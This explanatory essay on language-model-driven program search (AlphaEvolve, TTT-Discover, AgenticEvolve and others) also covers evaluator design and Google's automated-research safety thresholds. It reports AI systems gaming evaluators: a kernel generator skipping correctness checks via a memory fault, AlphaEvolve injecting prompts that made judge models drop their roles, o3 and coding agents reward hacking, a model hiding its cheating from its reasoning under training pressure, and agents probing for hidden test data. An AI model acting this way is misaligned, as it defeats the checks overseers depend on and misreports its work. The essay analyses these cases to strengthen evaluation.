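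Users of the social network X soon tested the kernels. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a subtle mistake in Sakana's code. In a statement reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana credited a reader who posts as main_horse with discovering that the system had found a way to cheat. A memory fault in the evaluation code had let kernels avoid the check for correct results in a number of cases.

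Sakana apologised, said it had made the evaluation more robust, and promised to revise the paper and its results. It also reported that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

Rewarding speed is risky because a candidate program can run faster by skipping the calculation, so the score is reliable only if the test for correct results is. This also applies to the evaluator for encryption on Google's chips. Such an evaluator is safe only if a candidate cannot access the memory or code that the check relies on. Running the candidate and the check in separate processes, and rechecking the result on another machine, would make this kind of fault much harder to exploit.

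### Proposers that know they are being scored

The triangle problem shows that a proposer need not understand the task to exploit its evaluator. AlphaEvolve was deliberately not told what the problem was, only that it had to produce 100 lists of numbers. In this respect it was much like the search that built the radio.

In their logic puzzle, by contrast, the cheap models playing the guards kept AlphaEvolve's perfect strategy to an average of $83 instead of $110. AlphaEvolve correctly identified these models as the bottleneck in its notes, and clearer wording raised the average to $94. It then proposed "prompt injection", which means inserting text that overrides a model's instructions, and wrote that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". In its next questions, it told the guards to drop their roles and answer truthfully, and the average reached the full $110. That is the right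 score for perfect play, but the program no longer solved the puzzle as the authors had set it.

Random mutation could hardly have found that exploit because, as with the five bugs in Lehman and colleagues' test, it rarely makes several coordinated changes at once. A model that can read about the task may write such an exploit in one attempt.

A warning can also reduce cheating. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, a participant gave OpenAI's o3 a model-training task. Another language model judged that o3 cheated in all ten runs. Stating the rules more clearly did not help, but adding a sentence that threatened disqualification for cheating reduced the number to three in ten. If the threat had no effect, a drop this large would occur in only about one in 650 such experiments, so the difference is probably real despite the small sample. But a search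 loop undoes much of the benefit. If each call has a 30% chance of producing an exploit, ten calls produce at least one 97% of the time, and selection keeps the one that scores highest.

Models other than o3 also do this. In tests for *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code both explicitly hacked the reward. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, although it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. Rare cases matter more when a model makes proposals for a search, because a habit that appears in one answer in 1,000 would appear about ten times in 10,000 calls.

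A model's knowledge of how the evaluator works can also be harmless. In a problem about stacking blocks as far as possible over the edge of a table, the prompt included the scoring code. The model noticed the code's rounding tolerance and placed the blocks slightly short of the limit to make sure the stack would count as stable. A model that understands its evaluator can use that knowledge to meet the requirement or to get around it, while blind mutation does not distinguish between the two. An invalid program is equally useless to the user whichever process wrote it, but the difference matters more to someone who wants to know what the model might do elsewhere.

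### What a passing score guarantees

Evaluators can be ranked by how much a pass proves:

| Evaluator | What a pass guarantees | What can still be wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | the stated theorem is true | the theorem may not be what the user meant | the Kakeya construction proved in Lean |
| Exact check | this object meets every condition in the code | a condition may be missing, or the pattern may fail at other sizes | 593 spheres with whole-number coordinates |
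| Randomised test | the program is probably right on most inputs of the tested kind | rare or unusual inputs | encryption on Google's chips |
| Simulator | the result is good in the simulated world | the simulation may differ from reality | walking robots in Sodarace |
| Model as judge | a language model approved | the model may be mistaken or misled | guards in the logic puzzle |

The ranking covers only whether a result that passes the check meets the conditions the check states. Exact arithmetic would not have fixed the triangle evaluator, because a straight line that lies below the true curve still lies below it when computed exactly. An exact result for one size also provides little evidence about other sizes. On a problem about sums and products of sets, AlphaEvolve slightly beat the best known growth rate for primes around a billion. The researchers concluded that the advantage came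 from the modest size of the sets and would disappear as the sets grew.

A program that gives a wrong answer for one input in 1,000 will pass 1,000 random tests 37% of the time (0.999 to the power 1,000). If the mistake also makes the program faster, the search will favour that program. Tests that stay the same throughout a run are weaker still, because programs can adapt to them. Pelleriti and colleagues used hidden tests to rescore programs from 30 combinations of runs and programming-contest problems. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

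Language models rank lowest as judges because a candidate that can send them text may be able to manipulate their answers. In a game where programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function, AlphaEvolve could question a cheap model that knew the function. It learned to phrase questions so that the model revealed it. Restricting the model to yes-or-no answers stopped this, but many of its answers to harder questions were wrong.

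Users can combine a quick check during the search with a stronger one afterwards. For polynomials with coefficients of 1 and −1, Georgiev and colleagues used a coarse grid of test points while AlphaEvolve ran and a finer one on the results. But if the quick check has a serious flaw, the whole population may have adapted to that flaw by the time the stronger check rejects the best program. Running the stronger check on the leading programs every few hours would limit how much of the search is wasted.

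### How much visible code helps

A defender of these systems can reply that such faults are unusually easy to find. When a trained neural network has learned to exploit its reward, researchers have to infer this from its behaviour, because the exploit is encoded somewhere in billions of weights. A search loop, by contrast, produces a program or an object, so anyone can read the code, run it on new inputs or check the 593 spheres again with different software. Outsiders exposed the AI CUDA Engineer's fault within days of its announcement, which supports this reply.

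It also shows the limits of the reply, because Sakana had published its claims before anyone noticed. Somebody has to check the result with a test that does not share the evaluator's flaw. Running the triangle evaluator again would have given the same wrong answer. The authors caught the mistake because the score beat the known optimum, but on an open problem, where the optimum is unknown, a small exploit would look like a new record.

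Reading the code helps less as programs get longer. Herrmann and Pallez had to watch FunSearch's Weibull rule run before they understood it, and AlphaEvolve's programs can be hundreds of lines long. Rechecking a set of vectors is easy, but rechecking a scheduling rule is hard when its harm would appear only after months of use or on inputs nobody thought to test. Both checks also happen too late to prevent damage that a candidate program does while the evaluator runs it.

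The model's own notes are useful evidence, as in the logic puzzle, where AlphaEvolve described its attack. But training can make such notes less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google accidentally applied a penalty for cheating to the model's written reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

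## What have the discovered programs changed outside the search?

Google uses several of AlphaEvolve's programs in its own data centres and chips. In each of the four cases Novikov and colleagues describe, Google runs the code so often that even a small gain is valuable.

| Task | Evaluator | Check before use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a machine for each job in Google's data centres | simulator replaying past workloads | recent workloads the search had not seen | recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources on average |
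| Choose tile sizes for a kernel that trains Gemini | running time on real TPUs | input shapes kept out of the search | kernel 23% faster, Gemini's training time down 1% |
| Simplify an arithmetic circuit in a TPU | area and power use of the circuit | verification, including by the chip's designers | fewer bits in the circuit; no figure for the saving |
| Speed up attention code on GPUs | running time, with a comparison against the old code on random inputs | human experts confirmed it for all possible inputs | kernel 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster; no deployment reported |

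### Choosing a machine for a job

Borg, the software that manages Google's clusters, assigns each incoming job to a machine. Every job needs both processors (CPUs) and memory, so a machine that has run out of one can take no more jobs. Engineers call whatever is left of the other resource stranded. Assigning the jobs is a bin packing problem with two quantities, closely related to the one-quantity problem for which FunSearch evolved its packing rules.

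An early version of AlphaEvolve started from the heuristic then in production and arrived at this formula:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here *c* is the CPU the job needs divided by the CPU the machine has free, and *m* is the same ratio for memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score, though it also weighs other objectives. Suppose a job needs 4 CPUs and 16 GB of memory, and there are four machines:

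| Machine | Free CPUs | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 |
| B | 16 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.50 | −3.25 |
| C | 5 | 64 GB | 0.80 | 0.25 | −4.56 |
| D | 3 | 16 GB | 1.33 | 1.00 | −4.42 |

The job goes to A, where it takes half of each resource. On C it would leave 1 CPU and 48 GB, and most of that memory would probably be stranded. The terms m/c and c/m add up to 2 when the job takes equal shares of both resources, and to more when the shares differ. They therefore favour machines whose free resources match the job's proportions. The terms *c* and *m* favour machines with more room. A machine with 40 CPUs and 160 GB free would score −2.2 and beat all four, whereas best fit would choose the tightest space.

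Machine D has too few CPUs to run the job, yet it scores higher than C because the formula doesn't check whether a job fits. This does no harm, since Borg first finds the available machines that can run the job and uses the formula only to rank them. Novikov and colleagues therefore call the decisions "effectively correct by construction". The skeleton in FunSearch's cap set program gave similar protection.

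The guarantee does not cover efficiency. A bad formula could strand more memory than the old one without ever choosing a machine that was too small. The evidence for efficiency comes from the simulator, the test on unseen workloads, and measurements taken after Google introduced the formula across its whole fleet. The fleet measurements agreed with the simulator, and they matter most because they do not depend on it. Novikov and colleagues do not explain how they separated the formula's effect from other changes in the fleet. They also compare the formula with the heuristic it replaced, not with what engineers might have found in the same time. Herrmann and Pallez's two-threshold rule, which beat FunSearch's packing rules after minutes of tuning, suggests that the formula could compare less well with engineers' work.

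Google chose AlphaEvolve for this task over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network instead of a formula. Novikov and colleagues say that the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. For example, an engineer can calculate the formula by hand to see why a job went to a particular machine.

### Kernels and a circuit

The second case is a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. A chip's fast memory can hold only part of a large matrix, so the kernel cuts the work into tiles. In a simple scheme with square tiles of side *t*, multiplying two n × n matrices means loading about 2n³/t values. Doubling *t* halves that number, as long as the tiles still fit in fast memory. The best size also depends on the chip, the compiler and the surrounding operations. Engineers had either run an automatic search for every new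 input shape, which interrupted their research, or written rules by hand, which took months.

AlphaEvolve evolved such a rule. The team collected input shapes from people who used the kernel, then used half of them to guide the search and the other half to test the result. The candidates could change only how the kernel divided the work, so they could not gain speed by skipping part of the calculation. For the same reason, the speedup does not come from the method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and Google uses it in production.

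The result for the chip circuit is weaker. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices. The designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google integrated the change into an upcoming chip. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that tools used later in the design process found the same improvement independently. The finished chip might therefore have been much the same without AlphaEvolve, although finding the change earlier can help the designers.

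In the fourth case, AlphaEvolve worked on FlashAttention, a widely used implementation of attention. Attention is the central calculation in the transformer networks behind most language models. AlphaEvolve edited the intermediate code that a compiler produces on the way to machine instructions, which exists for debugging and which programmers do not normally edit. Here a candidate program could change the calculation itself, so the team needed both the tests on random inputs and the experts' confirmation. The gains apply to one configuration of a heavily used model. Novikov and colleagues suggest building such optimisations into compilers later.

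### From internal tool to product

By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become "a core component of our infrastructure" at Google, according to an update by Novikov and colleagues. Google now uses it regularly to design TPUs. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache (a small, fast store for data a program may soon need again), a task that had previously taken people months. It also improved how Spanner, Google's distributed database, reorganises stored data. This reduced write amplification, the amount of data written to storage relative to the original request, by 20%. Other findings led to compiler strategies that reduce the storage software needs by nearly 9%.

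In the same update, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean says that AlphaEvolve proposed a "counterintuitive" circuit that went into the next generation of TPUs. It is unclear from the update whether this is a different circuit from the one that had unnecessary bits removed, or how much it saves.

Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and made it generally available on 9 July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). The service generates candidate programs, and the customer runs the evaluator on its own machines and sends back the scores. The customer can therefore keep its test data private, but has to provide the sandbox.

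Some of the reported gains are large. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 programs. FM Logistic shortened its warehouse routes by 10.4%, saving more than 15,000 kilometres of staff travel a year. In early tests on benchmark data, not in daily use, the software company Kinaxis improved forecasting accuracy by more than 22% and cut running time by over 90%. The advertising group WPP reported accuracy gains of 5–10% across different uses, where the May update had given a single figure of 10%.

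InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) notes that all these figures come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks, and that the announcement gives no prices. The announcement also leaves out customers for whom the search found nothing, so a new customer cannot tell how likely the method is to help.

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, used AlphaEvolve to improve the performance of its code editor by 15–20%. A director at the company says that "engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". InfoQ quotes a practitioner who thinks publications about such systems give the language model too much attention, and that the results almost always depend on a well-designed environment around it. Another doubts that the approach suits business software whose criteria for success are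 unclear.

### What a saving of 1% compounds to

Gemini proposed the rule that speeds up Gemini's own training, so a saving could in principle help to produce the next one. How far this goes depends first on how much of the training time the kernel used. If a step takes up a share *f* of the total and becomes *s* times faster, then

new total time = old total time × (1 − f + f/s)

With s = 1.23 and a total saving of 1%, *f* is about 5%. (If "23% faster" means that the running time fell by 23%, *f* is about 4%.) Even a kernel that took no time at all would have shortened training by only about 5%, and AlphaEvolve has already achieved about a fifth of that saving. Any larger saving has to come from other parts of the process.

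A single 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by one day, and does the same for later runs. The gain lasts, but it compounds only if each generation finds a new saving. Ten separate 1% savings would leave 90.4% of the original time (0.99¹⁰), and halving it would take 69. At one saving every six months, that would take more than 34 years.

Shorter training could also make the next discovery come sooner. Suppose that developing a new model takes six months, half of it training, and that each cycle finds another 1% saving on training. Ten cycles then take about 58.7 months instead of 60, a saving of about 40 days. The cycle lengths are made up and the calculation ignores every other source of progress, but longer or shorter cycles would not turn savings of this size into rapid acceleration. Larger savings might lead to rapid acceleration, and so might a model that finds savings more easily.

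In their 2025 white paper, Novikov and colleagues give a similar assessment. They call the gains "moderate" and say the feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve take on the order of months. The saving in engineers' time may be bigger than the 1%, since tuning the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of months of work. By the formula above, if a task makes up 10% of the work of developing a model and becomes 30 times faster, the whole still takes about 90% as long, because the rest of the work is no faster.

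The white paper also describes a more direct way for the search to improve the model that proposes its edits. Google could train the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve found, a process called distillation, so that the model produces in a few attempts what previously took a long search. If useful edits then appeared once in 100 samples instead of once in 1,000, the next search would need a tenth as many calls to find one, and might get further for the same money. Such gains could compound, unlike those from a faster kernel. However, a model trained on successful searches might improve only on similar problems, and the May 2026 update does not report that Google has trained one.

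### Google's threshold for automated research

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company intends to handle severe risks from its most advanced models. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google takes precautions. Version 3.1, from April 2026, has two such levels for machine-learning research and development:

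- Acceleration: the model has been used to speed up AI development, with the result that AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".
- Automation: the model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" who are trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

The concern is that AI research done by AI could advance faster than society can manage the risks. Someone who stole a model at the automation level and had enough computing power might soon reach capabilities far beyond the framework's other thresholds. Google DeepMind recommends strong protection of the model's weights at the acceleration level and even stronger protection at the automation level.

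The definitions do not name AlphaEvolve, but the reasoning behind them applies to systems like it. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows", not from a model alone. It gives this as a reason against requiring even costlier security at the acceleration level, since stolen weights would be less useful without the rest of the system. For example, someone who stole Gemini's weights would not also get Google's data-centre simulator or its TPUs.

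AlphaEvolve's savings can also count as evidence of whether Google DeepMind is near these levels. For most risks, the company has to allow for outsiders who put more effort into drawing out a dangerous capability than its own testers did. But it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so it may use its own rate of progress to judge whether it is near these levels. A 1% cut in training time is clearly short of a substantial acceleration, but the definition includes no numerical threshold for "substantial".

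The acceleration level is also odd in that a model reaches it only after progress has sped up. Google DeepMind tries to compensate with alert thresholds, which should be triggered before a model reaches a critical level. Once a model has reached one of the two research levels, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it or using it internally in high-risk ways. For misuse, such as help with cyber attacks, the rule covers only external release. Covering internal use is important for the research levels because a system that speeds up Google's research may never be released. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

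In October 2026, Google applied the framework to Gemini 4 Argon. Its safety report finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but finds that some components of the work are becoming automated, with humans still involved. The tile-size rule fits this description, because a search did work that engineers used to do by hand, while people chose the task and the rest of the development process stayed the same.

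### Ordinary engineering, or AI improving AI?

AlphaEvolve can be seen as a better optimiser that happens to contain a language model. Programs have been improving other programs since the 1980s, a practice called superoptimisation, and Novikov and colleagues place AlphaEvolve in that tradition. Before AlphaEvolve, engineers used automatic searches to choose tile sizes, and chip-design software removed unnecessary bits. Programs could also speed up their own production. A compiler that produces faster code can compile itself and will then run faster, but compiling itself again brings no further gain.

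The compiler analogy fails if each new model proposes better programs. Stronger models improved AlphaEvolve's results in ablations, so a successor to Gemini might find savings that Gemini missed. The May 2026 update also mentions contributions to the building blocks of neural networks and to synthetic training data. Such work could change what a model learns as well as what its training costs, but the update gives no figures for it.

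Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* in November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to upgrade themselves, was a major factor in the quality of Google's models and the pace of their release, as Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. According to Faisal, AI systems now help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, and he said humans would continue to oversee it.

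This account is hard to reconcile with the previous month's safety report, unless help with many separate steps can be a major factor without significantly accelerating the whole process. It is also second-hand, and the executive who made the claim had new products to promote. The tasks Faisal lists go well beyond those the white paper describes, so even if Kavukcuoglu is right, much of the credit may belong to systems other than AlphaEvolve.

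AlphaEvolve's published savings look like ordinary engineering with a weak feedback loop. Google could test whether the loop is getting stronger by running the same kernel search with Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 4, using the same evaluator and budget. If the newer model found much larger savings, or found the same ones with far fewer calls, there would be evidence of AI improving AI beyond the fact that Gemini worked on its own training code.

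## What changes when the proposer is itself an agent or learns during the search?

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, each candidate comes from a single call to a frozen model. During that call, the model cannot search the web, run its program before submitting it, or learn from earlier failures except through the prompt. Since 2025, researchers have lifted these restrictions one after another. Most of them also ran a simpler loop on the same problems, so we can estimate how much each restriction limits performance.

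### Searching the literature first

*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepEvolve, a system that adds a literature search before the coding step. One model plans research questions, a second searches the web for answers, and a third writes a short proposal with pseudocode. A coding model then implements the proposal, across several files if necessary. If the program crashes, a debugging model gets a few attempts to repair it. The evaluator and the program database work much as they do in AlphaEvolve.

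The ablation covers two of their nine tasks:

| Task (higher is better) | Starting program | Without literature search | With literature search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.815 |
| Packing 26 to 32 circles, average total radius | 0.389 | 2.735 | 2.981 |

On the molecules, the plain loop found its best program in the first generation and never improved on it. The circle result is less impressive than it looks, because the starting program was written for 26 circles and often gave invalid packings for other numbers, and good packings are already on the web. Debugging may also explain some of the difference, because the plain loop's result on the molecules is one that Liu and colleagues report for an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, and the imitation had no debugging model. With debugging, the share of programs that ran rose from 13% to 99%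 on another task.

Literature search mainly adds generality, since the system can draw on chemistry or biology that the model learned poorly or not at all. It also gives the model a little contact with the outside world, because its queries go to live websites, but the evaluator still determines which programs survive.

### Training the model on one problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained the model during the search instead of keeping it frozen. Their method, TTT-Discover, makes 512 attempts at a problem, adjusts the model's weights based on the scores, and does this 50 times. The 25,600 attempts cost about $500 per problem with an open model, gpt-oss-120b.

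Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt *a* with reward R(a) the weight

w(a) = exp(βR(a)) / average of exp(βR) over the attempts

and makes attempts with weights above 1 more likely and the others less likely. Take three attempts with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and let β = 2. The weights are about 0.05, 0.35 and 2.60. Training on the average would leave the middle attempt alone, because it is neither better nor worse than average. Here the model learns to avoid it almost as strongly as the worst one. (The real method adjusts β as it goes and adds a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.)

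TTT-Discover also keeps a store of earlier solutions to build on, as AlphaEvolve does. Yuksekgonul and colleagues switched the training and the store off separately and together, on a contest to write the fastest kernel for a calculation used in protein structure prediction. The running times are in microseconds:

| | No reuse of earlier solutions | Reuse of earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
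| Trained weights | 5,274 | 1,203 |

The best human entry took 1,371. Training alone saved 1.5%, and reuse alone saved 61%. Adding training to reuse saved a further 42%, enough to beat the human record. These are single runs on one task, but researchers rarely test two components in combination, and here training clearly helped more with reuse than without it.

In mathematics, TTT-Discover lowered the bound on Erdős's overlap problem from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876, a gain 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's own. It also lowered the bound on the first autocorrelation constant from 1.5031 to 1.5029. With the same model and number of attempts, OpenEvolve reached only 0.380965 and 1.5072, though its long prompts left too little room for many answers to finish. On the second autocorrelation constant, where higher is better, AlphaEvolve's 0.961 is still better than TTT-Discover's 0.959.

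Training makes the model more capable on one problem, and nobody expects the trained version to be useful on others. A new evaluator changes only the prompts if the model is frozen, but with training it also changes the weights θ, so the proposer itself adapts to the rewards. If the evaluator has a flaw, removing the flaw's effects requires discarding the trained weights as well as emptying the program database. In the three-attempt example, if the reward of 3 came from an exploit, training would make the exploit more likely on every later call.

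Bhan and colleagues call their search for Zarankiewicz numbers "reinforced", but they tailored the reward and kept the models frozen, so the models did not learn. A valid grid scores one point for each 1 it contains, and this total is doubled if it equals the record and quadrupled if it exceeds the record. If the record is 115, grids with 114, 115 and 116 ones score 114, 230 and 464. Each program also submits a second grid that may break the rule, and earns up to half a point for breaking it less often than chance would predict, so promising failures get some credit.

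### Agents that run experiments

AlphaEvolve scores a candidate only after the model has finished its answer. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives each island to an agent that keeps one conversation throughout the search. The agent can edit the program, write and run test scripts, read programs from other islands, and submit a candidate when it chooses. It can run up to ten experiments before each submission.

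To isolate the effect of the experiments, Peng and colleagues ran the same system with that tool removed. They also ran OpenEvolve, which makes a single request per candidate, with twice as many attempts. One task was online bin packing with the same item and bin sizes as FunSearch's OR datasets. The table shows the average excess over the theoretical minimum number of bins in five runs, with the cost per run:

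| Model | Agent with experiments | Agent without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42% ($1.08) | 5.54% ($0.42) | 5.74% ($3.06) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46% ($4.48) | 6.30% ($0.56) | 5.54% ($0.69) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70% ($3.69) | 5.98% ($0.34) | 6.13% ($1.10) |

The improvement over OpenEvolve came from the experiments. Without them, a persistent agent had no statistically significant advantage with any of the models. On the OR1 problems, the full system's rules averaged between 2.9% and 4.1%, compared with 5.3% for FunSearch's rule.

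One run shows how the agent used its freedom. It generated 400 sequences of items and measured where best fit wastes space. Bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item, accounted for 58% of the waste. It then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units free will have left over at the end. Below 20, U(L) is simply L, and above that it soon settles at between 7 and 11. The agent's rule puts an item of size *s* in the bin with the highest

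U(L) − U(L − s)

Suppose an item of size 52 arrives when one bin has 70 units free and another has 130. If we take 9 as a typical value of U for roomy bins, the first bin scores 9 − 18 = −9 and the second scores 9 − 9 = 0, so the item goes into the second, emptier bin. This scoring rule was the agent's first submission, and it cut the excess on the hidden test from 6.55% to 5.39%.

Experiments can also replace many evaluations. In a second set of tasks, the systems had to recover equations from data. One equation contained a wave whose frequency the standard fitting program could not find. The three agents with experiments scanned trial frequencies in their own scripts, and two submitted the exact form on their first attempt. An agent without experiments had to guess frequencies through the evaluator and succeeded on its 107th submission.

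Counting only submissions favors the agent, because its private experiments are also tests. Comparing by cost is fairer, and the result then depends on the model. With DeepSeek and Qwen, the agent clearly beat OpenEvolve at equal cost, but with GLM the two were nearly level on bin packing. Peng and colleagues used only small, cheap models and did not test whether the agent without experiments would catch up if given the same budget.

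This change adds agency in most of the senses compared earlier. The agent decides what to investigate, which program to build on and when to submit, and its decisions depend on one another over many steps. It also has more ways to misbehave. In an earlier run, a candidate program used a file path in an error message to find the training data. Peng and colleagues then shortened the error messages, but agents in the final runs still tried to reach hidden data. An audit found that none succeeded, although no operating-system sandbox was blocking them.

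### Joining systems in a chain

Google's work on Kakeya sets took a different approach. It left AlphaEvolve's design unchanged and used Deep Think and AlphaProof for the proof. AlphaEvolve alone can show that a construction works for the primes somebody tests, while the three systems together proved that it works for every prime of the right kind.

The chain therefore extends the guarantee on the result without giving AlphaEvolve more freedom. It depends on every step working, and in higher dimensions people still had to check the proofs. A chain can also combine a frozen proposer with a prover that updates its weights during use. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that the version of AlphaProof that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad generated easier variants of each problem and trained on them before attempting the original.

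### Teams of agents and a proof checker

Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, moved the proof into the search. Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI wanted better programs for quantum computers that do not exist yet. Ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted examples of such programs, so an evaluator that tests candidates by running them is of little use.

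The researchers instead write a specification in Lean that defines what the program must do and how to count the computational resources it uses, with gaps left for the program and the proofs. Teams of Gemini 4 agents fill the gaps. Each researcher chooses the team's structure, from a single agent to a hierarchy, and gives it general instructions to reduce resource use. Teams record results and dead ends on a shared wiki and criticise one another's ideas at scheduled conferences. Because agents can edit their own files, they could cheat by weakening the theorem or adding an axiom. A separate program therefore compares every submission with the original specification and accepts it only if the theorems, definitions and permitted axioms are unchanged.

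Each circuit is measured by its number of qubits times its number of T gates, which are operations that require many resources on error-corrected machines. The largest reduction in this product was for computing the arcsine function, from over 108 million to 370,000, a factor of more than 290. Most of the reduction did not need formal proof. The agents first searched among circuits that an ordinary computer can check in seconds, which brought the product down to 415,000, about 260 times lower than for the published circuit. Lean then allowed them to use a wider range of gates, which reduced it by another 11%.

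Proof mattered more in the larger problems. One was to simulate how hydrogen fuel in a fusion reactor slows down a fast helium nucleus. A standard simulation proceeds in steps, and it needs more of them if the qubits can represent states with very strong forces, even physically impossible ones. The agents moved the electrons onto a grid in space, where at most two can share a point, and used this to stop impossible crowds of electrons from adding steps. The new circuit needs 12.8 times fewer steps, with 1.42 times as many T gates in each, and 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650:

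12.8 / 1.42 × 5,650 / 4,338 ≈ 11.7

which agrees, up to rounding, with the reported reduction of 11.8 times.

Shirobokov and colleagues compare these results with the best published circuits. They do not report what a single-call loop would have achieved with the same model, specification and proof checker. The improvements are real, but without that comparison we cannot tell how much the teams, the wiki or the conferences contributed to them.

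### Does the single-call design still compete?

A proposer that is not an agent and does not learn often still does well on problems where scores are detailed and take little compute. AlphaEvolve still holds the record on the second autocorrelation constant, and Bhan and colleagues cheaply settled three open cases with frozen models. On Erdős's problem, 25,600 independent samples from gpt-oss-120b, with no evolution or training, gave 0.380906, which beats AlphaEvolve's published figure, though with a newer model. The design is weaker when each evaluation takes a lot of compute. In five of six cases, Peng and colleagues' agents needed at most 20 submissions to match what OpenEvolve achieved in a full run.

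The strongest evidence against adding more agency comes from *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026). Smith built an agent that had to follow the scientific method. It wrote down a hypothesis and a numerical prediction, changed the code, tested it, and reconciled the result with the prediction. When it got stuck, a second agent suggested a new way of looking at the problem. The resulting algorithm for finding short recurring patterns in DNA scored 0.842 on average, against 0.803 for a standard tool, and ran 11 times faster.

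Smith then removed parts of the procedure in a preplanned experiment with ten versions. Seven of them failed to beat one-shot samples from the same model and prompt. The full procedure did worse than blind sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version was a minimal loop that showed the model only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt. Smith concludes that such agents sample and recombine what the model's weights already hold from training, and that AlphaEvolve's designers were right to rely on populations and external selection.

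Smith and Peng and colleagues disagree less than it seems, because they tested different things. Smith mostly tested a prescribed routine of reasoning about results, while Peng and colleagues tested a tool that produces new information, such as the measurement of wasted space. An agent may gain a lot from such a tool and nothing from the routine. Smith's conclusion also rests on one problem and one model, GLM-4.7. None of these studies ran AlphaEvolve itself with a current Gemini model, so they compare newer designs with an imitation of AlphaEvolve.

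### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen predicted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI tools would tend to become agents, for two reasons. One is economic, because a system that waits for a person to approve each step is slow, and whoever lets it act alone will have an advantage. The other is that agents should be more intelligent. Deciding which data to collect, which experiment to run, how long to compute and what to train on are all choices of actions, and a system that learns to make these choices well should outperform one whose designers fixed them in advance. If so, a rule that AI must remain a tool would put those who followed it at a disadvantage, and they would constantly be tempted to break it.

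The bin-packing comparison supports the second part fairly directly, because the model was the same and only the freedom to experiment differed. TTT-Discover also supports it, although the researchers, rather than the model, designed the training rule. Smith's results show that the advantage is not automatic, since an agent that takes more steps without learning anything useful from them only costs more to run.

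The economic part of Gwern's argument remains largely untested. All of these systems, including AlphaEvolve, run without approval at each step, so none of the comparisons measures the effect of requiring a person's approval. The experiments also cover only a limited kind of action. An agent that runs scripts in a temporary folder and returns a packing rule is still a tool by Karnofsky's test, since someone else decides whether to use the rule. The pressure Gwern describes could therefore lead to much more agency inside the search without any more authority outside it, as long as the barrier between the two holds. The attempts to reach hidden data suggest that instructions alone are not enough to maintain that barrier.

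### The proofs of late 2026

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve were not designed to prove theorems, but other AI systems now do so at the highest level. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. In November, AI also contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous question about prime numbers.

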